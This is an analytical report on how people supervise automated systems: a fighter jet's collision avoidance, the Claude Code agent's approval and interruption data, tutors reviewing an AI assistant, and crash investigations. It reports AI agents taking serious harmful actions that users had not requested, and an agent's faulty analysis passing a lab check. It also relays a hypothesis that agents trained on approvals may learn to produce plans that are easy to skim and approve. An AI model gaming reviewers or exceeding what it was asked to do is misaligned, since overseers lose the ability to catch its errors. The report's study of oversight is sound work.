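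It is still odd that trust rose at all with a robot that was only 40 per cent reliable, because a failure in the model has one and a half times the effect of a success. If only the robot's results mattered, a robot that failed seven times in ten would lose about 3.5 times as much trust as it gained. In Kalluri's runs at that reliability, the losses were only about half the gains, so most of the gains must have come from something else, probably the messages that robots send to people nearby. Kalluri treats this as a discovery about when trust is fragile, but it could equally mean that the model overstates how much those messages raise trust.

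Only an experiment with people can decide between those readings. The model can show what follows from a set of assumptions and expose assumptions that lead to implausible results. It can also help researchers plan an experiment, for example by estimating how many missions it needs before teams with different robots would diverge. But the model can't show that people go on trusting a robot that fails, because its rules determine how the simulated people react. It also can't show resilience to unforeseen events, because the simulated people have fixed abilities and never invent a new way of working, such as having the photographer relay a message through the navigator.

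Kalluri also measures miscalibration as the difference between the trust score and the robot's reliability, so a trust score of 70 counts as ideal for a robot that is 70 per cent reliable. As with questionnaires, nobody knows whether 70 is the right score for such a robot.

### Can a planned failure measure readiness for an unplanned one?

Real participants do invent solutions, but under conditions that the experimenters have arranged. The drone teams in the first experiment met about 18 failures in ten missions. After the first few, they must have expected something to go wrong in every mission, so the later failures tested how well they handled trouble but not whether they were ready for it. The Volvo researchers preserved the surprise by presenting each driver with one obstacle after half an hour without incident. That is closer to real driving, but it yields only one observation per person,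 so it can't show whether the same driver would do better with a different hazard.

*Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) found that people in a driving simulation braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were wrong. Experimenters can vary how much good performance comes before a failure. *How Can I Trust You?*, for instance, placed the failure early in the drive for some of its 40 drivers and late for others, and told none of them about the system's limits.

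Researchers who plan a failure usually plan its solution too. The drone teams could get every missing reading from a teammate, and the researchers had defined success in advance as a good photograph of the target. In an unplanned failure, the best response may be to give up the target. An operator who abandoned the survey to warn the helicopter crew would score badly on area covered, although she had done the right thing.

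How well a team copes with one failure may not predict how well it copes with another. Lematta, Graham and colleagues (2021) had teams of three carry out reconnaissance missions in the video game Minecraft. They compared two teams that took about equally long to recover when one of their vehicles could no longer move. When a vehicle lost most of its vision in the next mission, one team recovered in 278 seconds and the other in 841. The researchers had picked these teams because they differed on the second failure, so the size of the gap can't be generalized to other teams. But a tester who had tried only the first failure could have rated the two teams as equally resilient.

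Lematta and colleagues propose measuring ordinary teamwork as well. In the team that recovered quickly, the pattern of speaking turns varied in a controlled way throughout both missions, while in the slower team it was close to random. If this held for many teams, the pattern would be a sign of readiness that doesn't depend on any particular failure, but this evidence comes from only two teams.

The coaching experiment is more encouraging about general readiness, because coaching aimed at display failures helped with failures of the AI pilot. Sharing information promptly seems to help in many kinds of trouble. Bainbridge had recommended training in general strategies for the same reason.

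People may also behave differently when nothing real is at stake. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on a University of Virginia project, describes an experiment in which pilots chose how to recover a simulated drone from cyberattacks. It warns that such responses may unavoidably differ from those in a real control room, and that the findings could be invalid if the simulation isn't immersive and complex enough. Real operators may do worse than participants if fear slows them down, or better if participants with nothing to lose don't bother to check.

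For these reasons, a poor result in a planned failure is stronger evidence than a good one. If more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they are looking at, on a test track and soon after being told to supervise the car, a manufacturer has little reason to expect better on a motorway after months of uneventful driving. A team that handles every failure on a list has shown only that it can handle those failures. Testers can make success more informative by having people outside the design team choose some of the failures, and by keeping those failures secret from the designers and participants. They can also include failures that have no complete solution and judge whether the operator limits the damage. In the flood survey, for example, testers might close the valley while one drone is inside it and too low on battery to turn back.

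## Observation of systems in daily use

Failures in daily use are unplanned and don't happen on most days, so researchers who observe working systems see fewer emergencies than experimenters do. But they can see whether people leave a system switched on and how they respond to its requests after handling many of them. They have studied a fighter jet that automatically pulls away from the ground, a coding agent and a university's learning assistant this way. The people who supervise these systems differ greatly in how much they learn about whether their own decisions, or the machine's, were right.

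### A fighter that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force's F-16 has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to prevent these crashes. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB News, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches that profile. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the terrain is clear, and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began installing the system in 2013, after nearly three decades of development.

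Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that a warning was not enough because warning systems are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The designers of Auto-GCAS, the system studied, followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

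Ranking ground avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and a needless pull-up may lead them to do so, which would remove all later protection. In a hypothetical example, a system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes, but that one pilot in ten turns off, would prevent about 88 per cent. A system that could prevent only 90 per cent would do slightly better if every pilot left it on.

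To learn when pilots would consider a pull-up needless, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier projects had measured the margin as height above the ground, but this team measured it in time. The software has to act within a "nuisance budget", which the team defined as the interval between the moment when a pull-up no longer seems premature and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

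Pilots also wanted the final say, and at first the test team let them override the autopilot at any time. In an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, NASA's Mark Skoog says this changed because an override of 0.3 seconds could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude in tests. The system now ignores the pilot's commands to roll or yaw during a recovery, so a disoriented pilot's stray movement is less likely to spoil it. Pilots can still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and can always turn the system off with a paddle switch.

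Two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass pilots look through to see ahead, move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system would act.

### What won the pilots over

Pilots met the system with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides. To find out what changed their minds, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots came around mainly because the system avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work in tests, the chevrons helped them anticipate it, and it pulled up the way they had been trained to.

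Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and concluded that they generally trusted the system appropriately. Their trust had grown because the system had saved lives, but they kept a healthy scepticism. The pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which would preserve their trust in the system whether or not they were right.

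In a survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12 per cent had ever experienced an activation. Most pilots therefore have to rely on other people's experience, which makes recorded saves matter a good deal. There were four confirmed saves by 2017. *Auto GCAS*, published by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, now reports 12, involving 13 pilots.

Pilots get unusually good feedback on how well Auto-GCAS performs. They feel a needless pull-up at once, and if the system fails to pull up when it should, the result can be a crash that investigators will examine. Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS is therefore more likely to match its performance than users' trust in most other systems in this report.

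The interviews are weaker evidence about which design choices produced the trust, because pilots experienced all the choices together and may not know which one persuaded them. Skoog, who helped test the system, also co-authored the test-pilot study, so not all of its researchers were outsiders.

Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before. The later field study found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. A pilot who flew lower because of them would be giving up safety margin for performance. Researchers could not detect this from the number of saves, which might even rise because more flights would come close enough to the ground to trigger the system. They would need to compare flight paths from before and after the system was installed.

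### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Someone supervising a coding agent gets much weaker feedback, because a bad change may cause no visible trouble for weeks. The largest body of data on such supervision comes from Anthropic's records of its own agent, Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

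Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

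In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Habituation is the most worrying explanation for the 97 per cent approval rate, and Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests reflexively. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, since they refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. But careful users would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were acceptable. If users refused only dangerous commands, and caught them at the same rate as the testers, 22 per cent of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce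 a 3 per cent refusal rate, which is hard to believe. In daily use, people probably refuse mostly because the agent is doing something they don't want, such as editing the wrong file, rather than because a command is dangerous.

The rejected plans show that people don't accept everything the agent proposes. However, a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it only to ask for a revision. A single command to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with. The difference between 39 and 3 per cent therefore reflects what people were asked to approve as well as how carefully they looked.

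Anthropic attributes the interruptions to experienced users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. But in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some the user had enough help to carry on alone.

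Part of the increase in interruptions also follows automatically from the larger share of sessions without prompts. Someone who sees a prompt before each action can refuse there and has less need to interrupt. If people always interrupted 1 per cent of turns in sessions with prompts and 21 per cent in sessions without them, doubling the share of sessions without prompts from 20 to 40 per cent would raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 per cent, assuming all sessions had the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more under the same settings. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions, and harder tasks lead to more interruptions at any level of experience.

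People also seem to monitor agents less on harder tasks. In systems that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### What the logs leave out

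A log shows that someone approved a command but not whether they should have. Anthropic looked for evidence on this question in sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval, and in 2.4 per cent of those where an automated check, called auto mode, reviewed the agent's actions instead.

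These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the software flags each kind of session. If it flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be higher in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work. The comparison makes it less likely that automated review is much worse than manual approval, but it doesn't show how many individual approvals were mistakes.

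Logs also don't record what people noticed. A programmer who reads every change and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has left the desk. Researchers can infer from an interruption that the user was paying attention at that moment, but they can infer very little when the user doesn't interrupt.

People who give up on an agent drop out of the data. Suppose 20 of 100 new users prefer automatic approval, and all 20 keep using the agent. If only 30 of the other 80 stay, 40 per cent of the remaining users prefer automatic approval, although nobody has changed their mind. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would distinguish a change in habits from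 a change in who is using the agent.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Asking supervisors about their work can reveal some of what logs don't record. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each had to comment on at least five conversations a week, judging how the assistant should have behaved.

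The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable. They complained that the task was repetitive and gave them little contact with students or each other, and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The subject came up less and less in the weekly staff meetings that a researcher attended.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface in several ways and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

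| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors liked picking more interesting ones, though the work stayed repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave them a sense of community |
| Replies to their comments | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions | It made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted to see continual improvement |
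| Messages to students | They created little contact, since students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Little used for its intended purpose, but one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |

Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, but all eight remained unsure whether their comments had an effect. The interface could have shown them an effect more often only if the course staff had used their comments more often. The lecturer had been reluctant to use the comments before checking their quality.

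Tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree and help them discuss it, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide what it should do. Similarly, a screen can show the drone operator how far a drone is from a helicopter, but her organisation has to decide what distance is too close.

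In their comments, the tutors praised the new contact with colleagues, yet all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made them notice how much was missing. The study covered eight people and about three weeks of use, and it introduced six changes at once, so it can't show which change had which effect. It also didn't measure whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes, so it is evidence about what makes people willing to do this work, not how well they do it.

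### Does using agents weaken the people who supervise them?

Two recent papers argue that dull work doesn't fully explain the problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They say companies neglect the first two because a pause button or approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

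Their best evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's result happened to be close to the true average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

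Reviewing an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe another study in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents born farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

These cases show that a correct answer can hide a faulty method and that a complete record may be too long to help, but not how often either happens. The biologists were also looking for faults, whereas most users just want to do their work. Passi and Singh's broader claim that companies treat users as a safety mechanism without equipping them for that role rests largely on their reading of current products and other research.

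In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about process operators to people who use AI agents. They argue that people who delegate work become worse at judging it and then approve more of it without understanding it. They add that if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

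Their paper is a position paper based on other people's research. They cite studies of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence makes skill loss plausible, but writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and the developers' shortcut might reflect time pressure. The two papers also don't independently support each other, since Samir Passi is an author of both.

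A direct test would follow the same supervisors for a year or more, regularly giving them some work with known errors and some tasks to do without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both practices as safeguards. Employers could plant errors in an agent's output and give supervisors who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

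They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as the work proceeds. This difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, which is long enough both to learn how the agent fails and to lose the habit of writing code themselves.

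### Fewer prompts and larger decisions

The developers reply that constant approval was never good oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that repeated prompts tire people until they stop reading them, and that some people turn off every check to avoid them. If software reviews routine commands, people can give their attention to a few larger decisions, such as whether the plan is right. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with these larger decisions.

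The critics agree with much of this. Mitchell and colleagues also want prompts only for decisions that need judgement, with automated checks for the rest. For the quarter of sessions that began with no permission checks, automated review is an obvious improvement. The remaining disagreement is about whether people will use the attention they save, and whether they will still know enough to use it well. Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt, because people who saw fewer prompts were no better at blocking unrequested actions.

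In the fruit-fly case, the task was clear and the expected plan was simple, but the agent skipped a step while carrying it out. Someone who had rightly approved that plan would still have received a faulty analysis. An automated check for destructive commands would probably have missed the error too, since the agent did nothing dangerous. To catch such mistakes, people need to examine some of the finished work in detail, even when the answer looks right.

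Auto mode is also spreading beyond programming. In October, Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but people who use an agent for legal or financial work may need considerable expertise to check the result. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to a business's critical live systems. Like Bainbridge's process operators, those users will need some other way to stay in practice.

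## What accident investigations show

Logs from daily use seldom show whether a person was right to leave a machine alone. But after a serious accident, investigators can often work out to a fraction of a second what the machine detected, what it displayed and where the person was looking. Their reports are most useful to designers when they distinguish between the technical fault, what the person could see, what the person could do and how much time there was.

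### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

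The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. A pilot could trim the nose back up with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

The pilots saw and heard many signs of trouble, but no alert referred to MCAS. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the angle sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the warning to aircraft with an optional display.

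Pilots could stop MCAS by using two switches to cut power to the tail's electric motor, and then move the tail by hand. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times without using the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the plane was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail kept them from moving it by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

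The Lion Air flight lasted about 11 minutes and the Ethiopian flight about six, but the safety case depended on pilots responding within seconds. According to a US congressional inquiry, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, while a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore faced none of the other alarms that the failure would have set off.

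US regulators approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail farther than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots must train for the fault in a simulator. Most of these changes make the aircraft more robust to a bad sensor, so safety depends less on how quickly a crew can diagnose it.

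### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

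| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
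| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman crossing at a steady pace as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

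Uber built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms and needless hard braking. The software gave no alert when the delay began because Uber expected the safety driver to have already seen the hazard. If the braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

The safety driver could have taken over at any time by braking or steering. Streetlights lit the woman's path and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

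An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. According to the investigators' figures, a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An earlier warning, while the software kept reclassifying the object, might have been more useful. But if the software often reclassified harmless objects too, drivers would soon have learned to ignore the warning.

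Automatic braking was more promising. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision-avoidance system, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and that of Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from one system over the other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre that staged the crash with a dummy also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

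About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Before resuming testing, Uber restored the second employee and Volvo's braking, removed the delay, and changed the software to keep an object's history.

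### Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Cars with partial driving automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. The NTSB has investigated several crashes of Teslas using one such system, Autopilot, starting with a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. In each case, it found that the driver had relied on the automation too much and stopped paying attention. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

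The investigators saw two design problems. The cars inferred driver attention from force on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Tesla also relied on drivers to use Autopilot only on suitable roads. After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better measure of attention and to make their cars block the system where it wasn't designed to work.

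Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. Even so, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia (NTSB final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
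|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph; the limit was 70 | 72 mph; the limit was 45, in a work zone |
| Time for which the stopped car could have been visible | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds; 7.9 at the speed limit |
| What the car did | No braking or steering away | No braking or steering away; requested a warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Driver in the last five seconds | Looked mostly at the central screen and at the road for about one second in total | Faced forward, probably looking at a phone; drunk |
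| What the gaze monitor recorded | Attentive | Looking at the windscreen |

Neither car had malfunctioned. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because at long range the sensors may misidentify a bridge or a sign as a stopped car. The owner's manual does not mention this. Emergency braking is a separate system that can respond to stationary cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current technology to do so at night and at such speeds. A driver who knew only that the car usually slowed for traffic could not have anticipated this limit.

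The gaze monitor gave an alert after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the San Antonio crash, the driver received two alerts in the last half minute. In the last five seconds he looked up three times, never for more than 0.4 seconds. The system counted these glances as attention, although they were too short for him to recognise a stopped car.

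Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets a stricter standard. To earn top marks, a car must also detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A monitor meeting this standard might have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds after the second alert, which the data don't show.

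In Philadelphia, a photograph from the monitor's camera showed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. A better camera could correct that error, but in Volvo's test-track study some drivers crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle.

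Limits on where a system may run have similar gaps. BlueCruise restricted hands-free driving to approved highways but allowed it in a work zone with narrowed lanes and a lower speed limit. Ford's speed assistance detected speed limits, but drivers could leave it off or set it to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use, adopt tighter speed tolerances and make the gaze monitor count repeated short distractions. It also wants US regulators to set standards for driver monitoring in all cars with partial automation.

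Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That is compatible with the findings, since the problem was largely what Ford had designed the system to allow. In a survey that the NTSB cites, between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving. Some of that comfort presumably comes from the design.

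### Waymo and the people outside the car

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to monitor. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides elsewhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

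The public accounts do not include a timeline like the one from Tempe, so the technical fault is less clear. Waymo had recalled 3,871 cars in June after similar incidents. In its recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

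In both kinds of incident, people nearby could see the mistake. A passenger told CBS News that in May he noticed construction signs and lights while his taxi sped up. The patrol officers in San Francisco were slowing traffic so that someone could clear debris from the road. Human drivers know to stay behind a patrol car that weaves across the lanes with its lights on, but this taxi tried to go around. It stayed back only after officers blocked it with their cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

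Emergency officials now have other ways to intervene, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and two miles in two minutes. An electronic boundary could therefore work well around a fire or a long closure, but it is too slow to help an officer when a taxi is approaching from behind.

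To be directable in those few seconds, the car has to respond to signals people already use, such as flashing lights, cones and hand gestures. It could also show that it has recognized the signal, for example with a light or message on its roof, so that a road worker knows whether to step back. A car that can't interpret a signal could slow down and request help from a remote employee, though stopping in a freeway lane is also dangerous.

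Waymo says that its driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Even if the company's own comparisons are exactly right, they don't contradict the DMV. The November incidents injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. Work zones also make up a small part of all driverless miles, so the cars could be safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous to road workers.

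### What a single accident can prove

Accident reports have an advantage over interviews and questionnaires because they can draw on recorded data. The Tempe safety driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. In San Antonio, the gaze monitor's summary rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence. Its detailed record of his glances showed that he was not, but a designer who had seen only the summary would have thought the monitor was working.

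However, the recordings have gaps. The main BlueCruise module saved no data from the San Antonio crash, so nobody knows whether its sensors detected the stopped car. Investigators can also disagree about the same data. In their final report on the 737 MAX crash, published in 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

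That objection could be criticized as hindsight. Someone who already knows which of several alarms matters can pick the right procedure without time pressure. Similarly, the people who calculated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds knew where the woman was. Other drivers sometimes provide a fairer comparison. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers, which suggests that the hazard was difficult even for someone who saw it.

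Because investigators start from failures, they also see few of the errors that people catch. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the tail motor and reached their destination. Their maintenance report did not mention the stick shaker or the switches they had used, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. If it had not crashed, few people would have heard that a crew had overcome MCAS. Investigators can't tell from two crashes how often other crews would have done the same.

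The same problem affects conclusions about attention. Many crashes involve distraction, but to know how much it raises the risk, researchers also need to know how often distracted drivers arrive safely. The Tempe driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode before the accident. If she looked away a third of the time on those trips too, most of her inattention had no consequences, which may be why she kept looking away.

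Crash counts don't fill this gap, because they depend on how well each company learns about crashes as well as how many occur. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to US regulators, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Many Teslas transmit crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB called.

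The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars from the 2013 to 2019 model years. Cars with partial automation did not crash less often than the same or similar models that had only features such as emergency braking. This suggests that the automation added convenience rather than safety, although newer systems may do better and the comparison doesn't explain why any one driver crashed.

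Records of successful interventions would help too. When an Uber safety driver took over, the tablet displayed a prompt to record whether the situation had been potentially hazardous or the software had merely behaved oddly. If companies published such reports alongside the miles driven, researchers could estimate how often people catch a machine's errors. The estimate would be too low, because a driver who has just avoided a collision may not stop to press a button.
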